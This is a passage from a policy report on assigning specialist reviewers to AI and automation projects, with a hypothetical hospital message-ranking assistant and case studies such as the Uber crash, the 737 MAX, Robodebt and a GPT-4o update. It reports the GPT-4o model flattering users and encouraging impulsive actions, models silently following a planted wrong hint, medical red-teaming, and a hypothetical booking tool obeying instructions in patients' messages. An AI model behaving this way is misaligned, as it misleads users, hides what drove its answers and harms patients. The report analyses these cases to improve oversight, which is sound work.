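The result changes if a high classification brings expensive duties as well as a review. The appliedAI Institute for Europe cites a 2021 estimate that a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year to comply with the AI Act for one product. Wrongly classifying a harmless product as high-risk could cost the company more than both missed projects in the example. If it wrongly classified a dangerous product as low-risk, users could be harmed and, once the duties apply, the company could be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to Lewis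 Silkin.

An organization can avoid much of this dilemma by deciding whether to consult a specialist separately from whether to impose the full set of duties. A clinician could spend an hour on the proposal for the message-ranking assistant while its booking powers and access to records are still undecided. Even at €100, that hour would be worth spending on any project with more than a 0.1 percent chance of needing a full review, provided the clinician could recognize the need. The group could postpone the expensive classification until the team had settled the design.

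The project team should not make the first decision alone, because it suffers most of the harm from a needless review and little of the harm from a missing one. A manager who promised the assistant by spring has a reason to avoid a two-month delay, while the harm from a missed blood clot falls on a patient who had no part in filling in the form.

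## Whether matched specialists find what others miss

Consulting a clinician early is worthwhile only if the clinician notices dangers that the project team or a general reviewer would overlook. Every rule that sends a project to a particular profession is based on the assumption that its members will notice such dangers. Researchers have seldom tested this assumption, and the clearest test, from 1992, did not involve AI.

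### Three groups and a telephone bank

In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) gave 64 people a printed conversation between a customer and a bank's automated telephone system. The customer tries to transfer $1,000, enters the accounts and the amount in cents, confirms the transfer, and only then hears a message refusing access. The evaluators looked for anything that would confuse customers or slow them down.

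The novices were computer science students with no training in interface design. The usability specialists had a graduate degree or several years of work experience in that field, and the "double specialists" also knew telephone systems. The table shows the share of the problems that one person found on average. The last two columns are averages of Nielsen's results for individual problems.

| Group | People | All 16 problems | Five telephone problems | Other 11 problems |
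|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 31 | 22% | 12% | 26% |
| Usability specialists | 19 | 41% | 32% | 45% |
| Double specialists | 14 | 60% | 73% | 54% |

Most of the double specialists' lead came from five problems that matter mainly when people listen instead of read. For example, the system gives the number of each menu option before describing it, so callers have to remember a number without knowing whether they need it. Among the double specialists, 71 percent noticed this, compared with 11 percent of the usability specialists. Nielsen singled out these five problems because the two groups' detection rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, which exaggerates the contrast with the other 11. Still, knowing about telephone systems clearly helped most with the problems specific to them.

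An organization can make up for some missing knowledge by adding reviewers. Five novices together found about half of the problems, and 14 found more than three-quarters. Two double specialists did slightly better than the 14 novices. But adding novices helps less when hardly any of them would notice a problem. Only one novice in 31 noticed that the system needlessly makes callers press the # key after most entries. If people notice problems independently, 14 novices have a little over a one-in-three chance of catching this problem, and two double specialists have a 92 percent chance.

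More than half of the novices found each of the three worst problems, so careful non-experts may catch much of what matters most. This is less reassuring for a hospital, because an engineer may see nothing wrong with a dangerous ranking of a patient's message, whereas anyone who has used a telephone can recognize a frustrating menu.

The experiment used one short conversation, and Nielsen compiled the list of problems partly from the evaluators' own answers. He also had no group that knew telephone systems but not usability, so his results can't show how well a clinician with no training in risk review would do. They do give some support to the English health service's requirement that a clinical safety officer have both clinical and risk-review knowledge.

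Nielsen also compared six interfaces and found that people who evaluated designs on paper tended to overlook missing features. A clinician reading the plan for the hospital's assistant might check the ranking rules without noticing that patients have no way to report that they are getting worse.

Specialists in the same field can also differ widely in how many problems they find. Lauesen and Musgrove (2005) analyzed an experiment in which 17 leading usability teams evaluated the same hotel booking system, and some teams identified far more problems than others. One matched reviewer may therefore not be typical of the field, so a comparison between professions needs several people from each.

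### Security flaws in code

Individual security reviewers also miss a lot. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to examine a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Years of experience, which Canada uses to qualify its peer reviewers, may therefore be a poor guide to how much a reviewer will find.

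Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) studied 135,560 review comments from two large software projects, OpenSSL and PHP, and found that working programmers raised security concerns in 35 of 40 categories of weakness. But the comments record only what reviewers noticed, and many people who work on OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, presumably know security well. Neither study shows how much more a security specialist would find than another competent programmer.

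### Tests of medical chatbots

Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025), in *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals to provoke bad answers from ChatGPT. Six reviewers with medical training then judged 20.1 percent of 1,504 answers inappropriate. The ChatGPT versions tested are long out of date, but the mistakes are still useful examples of what different people can spot.

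One answer gave a due date less than three months after the patient's last period, which anyone could see was wrong. Another ruled out a type of heart attack because the patient's heart tracing lacked the usual sign. A medical reviewer pointed out that the sign may appear only hours later, which an engineer would probably not know. In a third case, ChatGPT drafted a letter about a brain cancer diagnosis for a doctor who planned to leave it in the lobby of the patient's workplace. A privacy reviewer would have objected at once, even if the letter was medically accurate.

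Clinicians and engineers worked in the same teams, so we can't tell from the total which profession found more. Medical reviewers also decided what counted as inappropriate, which would favor clinicians in any comparison. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a systematic review, concludes that mixed teams find a wider range of errors. That is plausible, but a fair test would compare a mixed team with an equally large team from one field.

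In a smaller experiment, doctors and laypeople judged the same answers. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible*, collected answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from an online medical forum. Five doctors and ten laypeople rated the answers without knowing which model had written each one. The doctors saw clear differences between the models and rated ChatGPT highest on most measures, while the laypeople liked all three about equally.

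But the two groups used different scales. The doctors rated qualities such as accuracy, urgency and possible harm, while the laypeople rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on the advice. Nobody asked the laypeople to look for errors, so the experiment can't show how many they would have missed. The experiment is still a good reason not to treat patients' satisfaction with the hospital's assistant as evidence that its rankings are safe.

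The models had another weakness that neither group could have found just by reading the answers. Afolabi and colleagues also gave the models 100 medical exam questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option. The models chose that option 74 to 85 percent of the time, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. A tester has to ask the same question with and without the hint to find this. The hospital's comparison of rankings with and without the daily target works the same way, and a clinician might not think to make it.

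Software can do some of the specialists' work once people have decided what to look for. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) compared an automated judge's scores with those agreed on by two senior clinicians for 48 answers from each model tested. The weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.78 to 0.86. That is close enough to let software score thousands of answers while clinicians check a sample. But the software applied an existing scoring guide, so its agreement with the clinicians doesn't show that it would recognize a danger missing from the guide.

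### Recalls of AI medical devices

Recalls concern products that people have used, whereas comparisons of reviewers count problems on paper or in test answers. Recalls are also among the few outcomes available. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the vast majority of AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared have no prospective study of patient outcomes.

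*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 devices, 60 of which had recalls. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance. Recalls were even more strongly associated with being made by a publicly traded company (odds ratio 5.9).

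Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern at first. Among 903 devices, companies had recalled 7.8 percent of those without a clinical study and 2.6 percent of those with one. The gap shrank once the researchers accounted for other features, such as whether a device included hardware. They then estimated that a typical device had a 4.9 percent chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and a 3.7 percent chance if it had one, with large uncertainty around both figures.

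There were 17 recalls among the 218 devices without a study. If the raw difference were entirely due to the missing studies, doing them would have prevented about 11 of those recalls. The adjusted estimates lower that number to about four.

Even four may be too many to credit to a reviewer, because a clinical study tests a device on patients or their data, which is different from having a clinician examine the plan. A company could employ ten doctors on a design team and publish no study, or publish a study that no independent clinician had checked. Studies also don't prevent every recall. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, the source of the data on the 903 devices, reports that 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a clinical study.

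Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A careful company may recall a device for a fault that a careless one ignores, and a popular device gives users more chances to discover faults. The two analyses draw on the same FDA list, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

The reasons for the recalls are more suggestive. Ren and colleagues found reports of problems with how people used 12 of the 43 recalled devices. A clinician who knows how a busy ward works might foresee that nurses will read a ranking as a diagnosis, or stop looking at the bottom of the list. But nobody has checked how many of these problems a clinician would have predicted.

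### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Finding a problem helps only if the project changes. At Stanford University, some AI research grants are conditional on the Ethics and Society Review, which examines a project's risks to society. At least two professors read each proposal, one from the project's broad field and one with a complementary background.

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the first year, when the panel reviewed 41 proposals. On 26 of the 35 smaller grants, the professors raised issues that the applicants had not mentioned, but they suggested specific ways to reduce a risk on only six. In a survey, 58 percent of the researchers who responded said the process had influenced their project's design. Four people named concrete changes in follow-up interviews, and one had made privacy the project's main research question.

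One of the panel's questions would also apply to the hospital's assistant. A team was building an AI tutor meant to keep students engaged over the long term. The professors, none of whom had the title of alignment reviewer, asked whether the tutor would learn to focus on students who were likely to stay anyway, since that would be the easiest way to improve its results. The team promised to consult experts in educational equity throughout the project.

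The program had reviewed more than 160 proposals by November 2024, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centered AI. In one case, a team planned software to predict the toxicity of new chemicals and realized that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel asked for stronger precautions. The team then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the panel for more help.

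These accounts are encouraging, but people who run the program wrote them, and there is no comparison group. Some applicants chose the grant because it included the review, so they may have been unusually willing to change their plans.

Criticism from reviewers at an AI conference seems to have much less effect. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed 446 papers that were resubmitted elsewhere after a reviewer had raised an ethical concern. In 83 percent of cases, the authors didn't change the methods and procedures the reviewer had questioned, though many revised the wording. Stanford's 58 percent comes from researchers' own opinions, so the two figures aren't comparable. Stanford's panel could also hold up funding, whereas the conference reviewers had no further say once a paper had been rejected or withdrawn.

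Nishi and colleagues recommend matching reviewers more closely to a paper's field, partly because authors dismiss criticism that they consider a misunderstanding. A matched reviewer may therefore be more persuasive even without finding more problems. For example, a surgeon can't easily dismiss another surgeon's warning that a tool is unsafe by saying the critic lacks operating room experience.

### The missing experiment

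No published study appears to have given the same AI project to matched and unmatched reviewers and compared what they found. The six outsiders who examined Google DeepMind's safety case noted that their more experienced members spotted more of the eventual concerns, but six is a small group. Stanford may already have better data, since its panel pairs a professor from the project's field with one from another field. Bernstein and colleagues counted new issues by project, but if the records still show who raised each issue, someone could count them by professor.

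A proper experiment could plant 20 flaws in a proposal for the hospital's assistant, five each in security, privacy, clinical care and alignment. One clinical flaw might be a ranking that ignores a patient's recent long-haul flight, and one security flaw might be a booking tool that obeys instructions in patients' messages. Reviewers from each field would spend ten hours reading the whole proposal alone and report every problem they saw, inside or outside their own field. Each reviewer would be matched to five of the flaws and unmatched to the other 15.

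A fifth group, made up of experienced engineers, would do the same with a checklist covering all four kinds of risk. If the engineers found nearly as much as the specialists, organizations could save money by writing better checklists. The researchers could also give the proposal to a language model. Judges who didn't know which reviewer had reported each problem would rate its severity. They would also count false alarms, because a reviewer could find every flaw by objecting to everything.

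The number of people needed in each group is roughly

16 × (*s* / *d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation of reviewers' scores within a group and *d* is the difference the researchers want to detect. This gives them an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5 percent significance level. In Nielsen's experiment, the double specialists led the usability specialists by about 20 points. If individual scores also varied by 20 points, 16 people per group would be enough. To detect a 10-point difference, the researchers would need 64.

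With five groups of 16, the experiment would take 800 hours of reviewers' time, or €80,000 at €100 an hour. That is too much for one hospital but little for a government that requires such reviews nationwide. The researchers should repeat the experiment with other kinds of projects, including finished systems whose faults are now known, because planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones.

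Showing that matched reviewers prevent accidents would be much harder. If they cut the share of projects with a serious accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, researchers would need about 2,300 projects with matched reviewers and 2,300 with unmatched ones to detect the difference reliably. A hospital group with 60 projects a year would take about 77 years to supply them. Researchers could more easily assign real projects to matched or unmatched reviewers at random and compare how the designs changed.

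The hospital group can start collecting evidence without an experiment. Its reviewers could write down their findings separately before they meet, and the group could record who found each problem and whether the team fixed it. After a few years, it would know whether its clinicians had found dangers that nobody else on the list had noticed.

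## Failures in which the needed expertise was absent, overruled or late

A hospital group will learn slowly from its own reviewers' recorded findings, because serious accidents are rare. It can learn sooner from failures that others have investigated, since a good inquiry establishes who reviewed a system, what they knew and who made the decision.

Needed expertise can fail to influence a project in four ways:

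- absent: nobody with the expertise takes part in the review
- misclassified: the organization rates a danger too low, so the right people examine it too little or not at all
- overruled: a specialist raises a concern and the people in charge go ahead anyway
- late: the specialist joins, or learns the important facts, after the main decisions

A large project can fail in several of these ways because it involves many reviewers and decisions. The five cases below concern a self-driving car, an airliner, a chatbot, a welfare system and school grades. The airliner and the welfare system used ordinary automation, not AI, but their records give an unusually clear picture of how organizations lose the expertise they need.

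### A test fleet without a safety manager

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movements, so it could not predict where she was going.

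The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, and it relied on the driver to take over. The driver was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the contributing factors.

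Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. That duty fell to the head of operations, who had no experience in safety management. The arrangement also lacked independence, because the person responsible for running the tests had to judge whether they were too dangerous.

Several decisions before the crash made the operator's attention more important and less reliable. Uber switched off the emergency braking Volvo had built into the car, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew from two people to one. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Each decision had a practical explanation, and a specialist in safety management would have been the natural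 person to consider them together. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The company already knew enough to foresee the danger. Its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing in the middle of a block, and its training prepared them for this. But nobody was responsible for turning that experience into a software requirement.

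Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the fatal crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. A manager without safety training could easily find this record reassuring and conclude that other drivers were the problem. A safety specialist would also ask which accidents the fleet had avoided only because an operator was paying attention.

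After the crash, Uber created an independent safety department and hired people with more than 20 years' experience in safety management to lead it. Uber also put a second operator back in each car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. The NTSB concluded that these changes began to address the deficiencies, but did not claim that a safety manager would have prevented the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to stop the car, even in a badly run test program.

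### How a hazard rating shaped the review of the 737 MAX

Boeing built the 737 MAX by fitting larger engines to an older airliner. In some conditions the engines tended to push the nose up, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could move part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

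Aircraft engineers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how strict the safety requirements are. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS as "major", the second-lowest rating, meaning it expected reduced control or a heavier workload for the crew, but not a crash. Boeing then had to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, that the design met the requirements for a major hazard.

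The rating came partly from tests in a flight simulator. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing moved the simulated tail as MCAS would but did not simulate the broken sensor that could trigger this movement, so the test pilots had only the tail movement to deal with. On the real flights, the broken sensor also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would recognize the tail movement and respond at once, but the crews of the two aircraft that crashed did not respond that way.

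A human factors specialist, who studies how people use machines under real conditions, would have been well placed to question that assumption. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), prepared by experts from NASA and ten aviation authorities, found that the FAA had "very few" such specialists on its certification staff. The FAA's engineers sometimes had limited knowledge of important technical features of the aircraft.

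In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and gave it more power to push the nose down. It had pilots test the new version in a simulator and kept the rating at "major". The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS* reports that, by then, a revised assessment had found that the failure would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than 10 seconds to react, but Boeing assumed pilots would react within four. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds in a simulator in 2012.

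In an earlier analysis, Boeing had found that a failure of the angle sensor could be catastrophic, but it accepted the risk because such a failure seemed extremely unlikely. This shows the danger of letting low likelihood outweigh high severity. Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document, and the FAA never received it.

The table shows how the design and the division of review work changed. A certification plan covers one part of the work needed to show that an aircraft meets the rules. Where the FAA delegated a plan, Boeing employees gave the approvals on the FAA's behalf.

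| Date | What happened to MCAS | Plans delegated to Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| June 2013 | Boeing decides to present it as a change to an existing system | Not reported |
| Late 2013 | The original, weaker design is still in place | 28 of 87 |
| March 2016 | Boeing makes it stronger | Not reported |
| Late 2016 | The rating is still "major" | 79 of 91 |
| March 2017 | The FAA certifies the aircraft | 91 of 91 |

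FAA test pilots learned that MCAS had become stronger, but the FAA engineer who reviewed the safety assessment did not, and he recommended giving Boeing oversight of the system. The House committee's staff add that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought more scrutiny from the FAA. A low rating can therefore go uncorrected, because it makes review by the people who might have raised it less likely.

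The Joint Authorities Technical Review suspected that so much work went to Boeing partly because the FAA had too few specialists to do more itself, and not only because of the rating. Its members accepted delegation in principle, since most aviation authorities use it, and thought that it need not reduce safety if the regulator stays well informed. The FAA, however, was poorly informed about MCAS. Boeing officials mentioned the software to the agency in 2012 and 2013 but did not emphasize it, according to Insurance Journal (2020).

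Investigators disagree about how far Boeing meant to mislead the regulator. The House committee's staff describe a "culture of concealment". The Transportation Department's inspector general is more neutral, describing communication gaps and a "significant misunderstanding" in a summary of its 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. This reflects worse on the process than a breach would have, because following it more strictly would not have corrected the rating.

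A sorting rule that relies on the applicant's description can fail if the applicant is dishonest or too optimistic. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing also did not consistently update its hazard assessments as MCAS changed. The review's members recommended that manufacturers have a safety team independent of the designers, with the authority to influence the design.

The FAA also received Boeing's formal risk assessment of the software late, only a few months before certification, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. FAA managers said this timing was not unusual. The agency made its first detailed analysis of MCAS in January 2019, more than two months after the first crash and two months before the second. When the FAA later considered whether the aircraft could return to service, it kept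 the decisions about the redesigned parts for itself, HSToday reports.

### Testers who thought a chatbot seemed off

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update four days later because the model had become sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that this could affect users' mental health or encourage risky behavior. The company gives no count of people harmed.

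The update had gone through a substantial review. OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's skills and behavior. Experienced staff spent time talking to it in what the company calls "vibe checks". Safety tests could stop a release, but they focused on people who might use the model to do harm. Finally, a small number of users tried the update, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of people using the old version.

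The automated tests looked good and users liked the update, but some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's leaders released the update anyway, which the company now describes as the wrong decision.

The software developer Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the numbers over the testers. That is correct, but none of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. They were designers who knew the company's written description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. Even people with closely relevant experience can notice that something is wrong without being able to identify it.

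OpenAI also had relevant knowledge that it did not use. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model. But this research was not yet part of the release process, which had no test for sycophancy. With such a test, the leaders could have weighed a bad result, rather than just a feeling, against the good results.

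The trial with users was a poor substitute. People may enjoy sycophancy, so their approval is weak evidence that a model is free of it. OpenAI had also begun to use people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which probably made the model more agreeable. The company then relied partly on users' approval to decide whether the result was good enough, so the check had the same weakness as the training.

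No single change fully explained the fault. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and it thinks that together they may have weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy under control. A reviewer who examined only the new feedback ratings, or only the changes to the model's memory, could easily have approved what they saw.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is an expert's judgment. That promise addresses the testers' lack of influence. OpenAI also added tests for sycophancy, which it had not been measuring.

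### Lawyers and statisticians

The lawyers who examined Australia's Robodebt scheme could identify exactly what was wrong with it. From 2015, the government used it to find people who might have been overpaid welfare. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Averaging a year's income across fortnights works badly for people with irregular jobs. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits in the second half. The average is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden income while on benefits. The system could then calculate a debt even though the person had reported everything correctly.

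A royal commission into the scheme found in 2023 that lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that such averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 left out the warning. In 2018 an outside law firm concluded in a draft that the method was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after the solicitor-general also advised against it. By then it had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people, according to a federal judge's 2021 ruling.

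Robodebt's reviewers had the relevant expertise and found the central flaw before the scheme began. No rule for assigning specialists can achieve more than that, and officials could still keep the reviewers' advice from the people who needed it.

In England, a disagreement about confidentiality kept two specialists out of the review of a grading model. After the 2020 pandemic closed schools, the exam regulator, Ofqual, replaced the canceled exams with a statistical model that adjusted teachers' proposed grades using each school's past results. In April, the Royal Statistical Society offered the help of two experts. According to the society, Ofqual wanted them to sign an agreement that would have kept them from commenting publicly on the model for years, and the society refused.

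When pupils received their A-level results in August, about 39 percent of the grades were lower than their teachers had proposed. The government abandoned the model's grades four days later. The evidence about the missing expertise is weaker here than in the other cases, because it comes from the society, which had offered to help Ofqual but could not agree on terms. Ofqual had its own statisticians and outside advisers, but the society thought too few of its statisticians were independent of the exam system.

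Ministers had also asked Ofqual to keep grades broadly in line with earlier years. Two more statisticians could have explained how unreliable a school's past results are as a guide to one pupil's grade, but they could not have removed that political requirement. A regulator can have good reasons to keep a model secret before results day, but it has less reason to restrict criticism for years afterward. Ofqual lost the reviewers who most valued their independence because of that restriction.

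### The cases compared

The table lists the main failure in each case first.

| Case | Review it had | Expertise missing or set aside | Harm | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test car | Safety duties given to the head of operations | Safety management | One death | Absent |
| 737 MAX | Boeing's safety assessment and FAA certification | Human factors; FAA engineers who knew the final design | 346 deaths | Misclassified, absent and late |
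| GPT-4o update | Automated tests, expert testers and a trial with users | A test for sycophancy; the testers' doubts | No count of people harmed | Overruled and absent |
| Robodebt | Legal advice from inside and outside the government | The lawyers' conclusions | At least A$1.7 billion in wrongful claims | Overruled, then late |
| Exam grades | The regulator's own statisticians and advisers | Independent statisticians | Pupils with wrongly lowered grades | Absent, after an offer of help |

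Each of these cases involved another failure besides lateness. The FAA analyzed MCAS late because the software had seemed unimportant, and the solicitor-general's advice on Robodebt came late because officials had set earlier advice aside. An earlier review would have helped the FAA only if Boeing had also supplied the right information.

Sorting projects by their possible consequences would have flagged Uber's road tests for review, since a car can obviously kill someone, but it would not necessarily have required a safety manager. A separate trigger for any test on public roads could have required one. Neither rule would have helped with Robodebt, where lawyers were already involved. Sorting by capability would probably have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the updated model could give bad advice without a dangerous new capability.

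### Problems with hindsight

Investigators start with an accident and work backward, so the warnings they find look clearer than they did at the time. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Testers had said that the last one felt slightly off. The company's leaders should have stopped to find out why if testers had said this only once, but they would have learned very little from the comment if testers had felt the same about all five. OpenAI has not published how often its testers had such doubts, so outsiders can't judge how strong the warning was.

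Successful reviews are documented much less than failed ones, because nobody holds a public inquiry when an engineer persuades a colleague to use two sensors instead of one. The FAA's certification process had also helped to produce an exceptionally safe industry. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than 10 years. A reader who knew only about the 737 MAX would think far worse of that process than its full record justifies.

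For the same reason, the cases can't show how common each kind of failure is. Absent expertise may appear often in inquiries partly because investigators can more easily tell that a post was empty than that a competent reviewer had too little time. Statistical comparisons of reviewers could help, but few exist.

The people who wrote these accounts also had interests in how the events were explained. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake to its customers. Democratic staff wrote the House committee's report on the 737 MAX without the Republican members' staff. The NTSB has less at stake, since it neither runs test fleets nor certifies aircraft. But even a careful investigator can't repeat the Uber tests with an experienced safety manager to find out whether the woman would have survived.

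### When better assignment would have been enough

Even if the right specialists had examined each project, someone would still have had to act on their findings, and in some cases there was already someone to do so.

The 737 MAX is the strongest case for a better rule for assigning reviewers. The FAA could already refuse to certify an aircraft, so no new veto was needed. It might have been enough to require an independent safety engineer and a human factors specialist to rate MCAS again after the 2016 redesign, provided they had access to all of Boeing's test results, including the one in which a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond.

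At Uber, an experienced safety manager with no formal power might also have prevented the crash, since the company accepted most of what outside advisers recommended afterward. But by then it was under investigation, and Arizona's governor had suspended its tests. Six months earlier, it might have refused a manager's request for a second operator in each car.

Better assignment of reviewers could also have helped OpenAI. A specialist in sycophancy could have measured the problem that the testers only sensed, and leaders who trusted numbers might have listened. It is less certain that they would have given up an update that users liked.

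Assigning lawyers to review Robodebt was clearly not enough. They needed a way to stop the proposal, or at least to make sure that every minister read their advice. Assigning outside statisticians to the English exam model probably would not have been enough either, because they would have been advising a regulator that had instructions from ministers.

A better assignment rule would therefore probably have been enough in one of the five cases, might have been enough in two, and probably would not have been enough in the other two. These judgments are counterfactual, and someone with more faith in managers could reasonably conclude that better assignment alone would have been enough at Uber and OpenAI.

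### Who should be able to stop a project

A specialist's veto does little good if the specialist depends on the project. Some Boeing employees had the authority to check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. In 2016 one of them raised concerns about repeated activation of MCAS and about faulty sensor readings, which were later central to both accidents. According to the House committee's staff, Boeing did not properly address the concerns and the employee did not tell the FAA. In a company survey of these employees that year, 39 percent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

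The power to stop a project can also belong to the wrong person within a regulator. According to the House committee's staff, FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft, the 787. The FAA still had a veto, but the experts who saw a danger could not use it.

Giving every specialist a permanent veto would cause other problems. People may blame a reviewer for an accident but rarely for a useful product that never appears, so a cautious reviewer has a reason to refuse too often. Project teams might then describe their work as harmless to avoid review, which would make under-classification worse. When two specialists with vetoes disagree, as privacy and security reviewers can over detailed logs, there may be no design that both will approve.

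A specialist's power to block a project should depend partly on the question under review. Whether a government may collect a debt is a matter of law, and saving money doesn't make an unlawful method acceptable. A lawyer's objection should stop a debt-collection scheme until a more senior lawyer, who doesn't report to the program's managers, has settled the point. Australia's solicitor-general eventually settled it for Robodebt, about four years after the scheme began. Whether a chatbot has become too agreeable is a matter of degree, so giving one tester a permanent veto would be hard to defend.

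For questions of degree, a temporary hold works better. Any assigned specialist could delay a release for, say, a week by stating a concern in writing, and the team would use that time to investigate. Only a named senior person outside the project could end the hold early or release the product despite the objection, and that person would have to record the reasons. If OpenAI's testers had used such a hold on all five major updates to GPT-4o, the delays would have totaled five weeks in about a year. That matters in a competitive business, but it is a small delay for a product that many people rely on for personal advice.

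A hold on the update would have given OpenAI's testers time to find examples of what bothered them, and examples are harder to dismiss than a feeling. It would also have left a record, so the company could later count how often its testers' doubts had been justified. It would not have guaranteed a better decision, because OpenAI's leaders could have waited a week, found no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

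If the hospital group's assistant misses too many emergencies, the clinician should be able to do more than call a temporary hold. The group could agree on the highest acceptable rate in advance. If the assistant exceeds it in testing, the rankings should not affect real patients until the team has fixed the problem. Neither the project manager nor the medical director should be able to waive that limit merely because the launch date is near. For less clear concerns, such as a pattern of doubtful messages near the bottom of the list, the clinician or the alignment reviewer could call a one-week hold, and the medical director would decide what to do next.

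The privacy reviewer's objection should stop the project if using the records would be unlawful, but only delay it if the question is whether a lawful design could use less data. If a test shows that a patient's message can cancel someone else's appointment, the security reviewer should be able to suspend the assistant's access to the booking system immediately. Staff could keep using the rankings in the meantime, as long as the flaw didn't affect them.

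The group should also test the assistant under realistic conditions. Boeing's pilots handled MCAS in a simulator without the other alarms that the broken sensor would set off. A nurse with nothing to do except look for mistakes might likewise notice every badly ranked message. The clinician should ask for a test on a busy Monday morning before accepting that the staff will catch what the assistant misses. If nurses say they like the shorter list, the group should check which messages have disappeared from the top of it.

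## At which stage each specialist should enter

A clinician who joins while the hospital group's assistant is still an idea can change almost anything about it, but has only a short description to read and can't tell how often it would miss an emergency. Once there is an assistant to test, the clinician can ask for it to be tried on a busy Monday morning. By then the team has chosen a model, signed a contract and connected the patients' records, so if the clinician finds that the design is wrong, the group has to redo part of the work.

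In an invented example, a project has 10 serious flaws. An early review finds four of them, and each takes a day to fix because the team only has to change a plan. A late review finds 80 percent of the flaws that remain, and each takes 10 days to fix because the team has to rebuild and retest part of the system. The table shows the average results of each choice.

| Reviews | Flaws found | Days spent on repairs | Flaws left |
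|---|---|---|---|
| Early only | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Late only | 8 | 80 | 2 |
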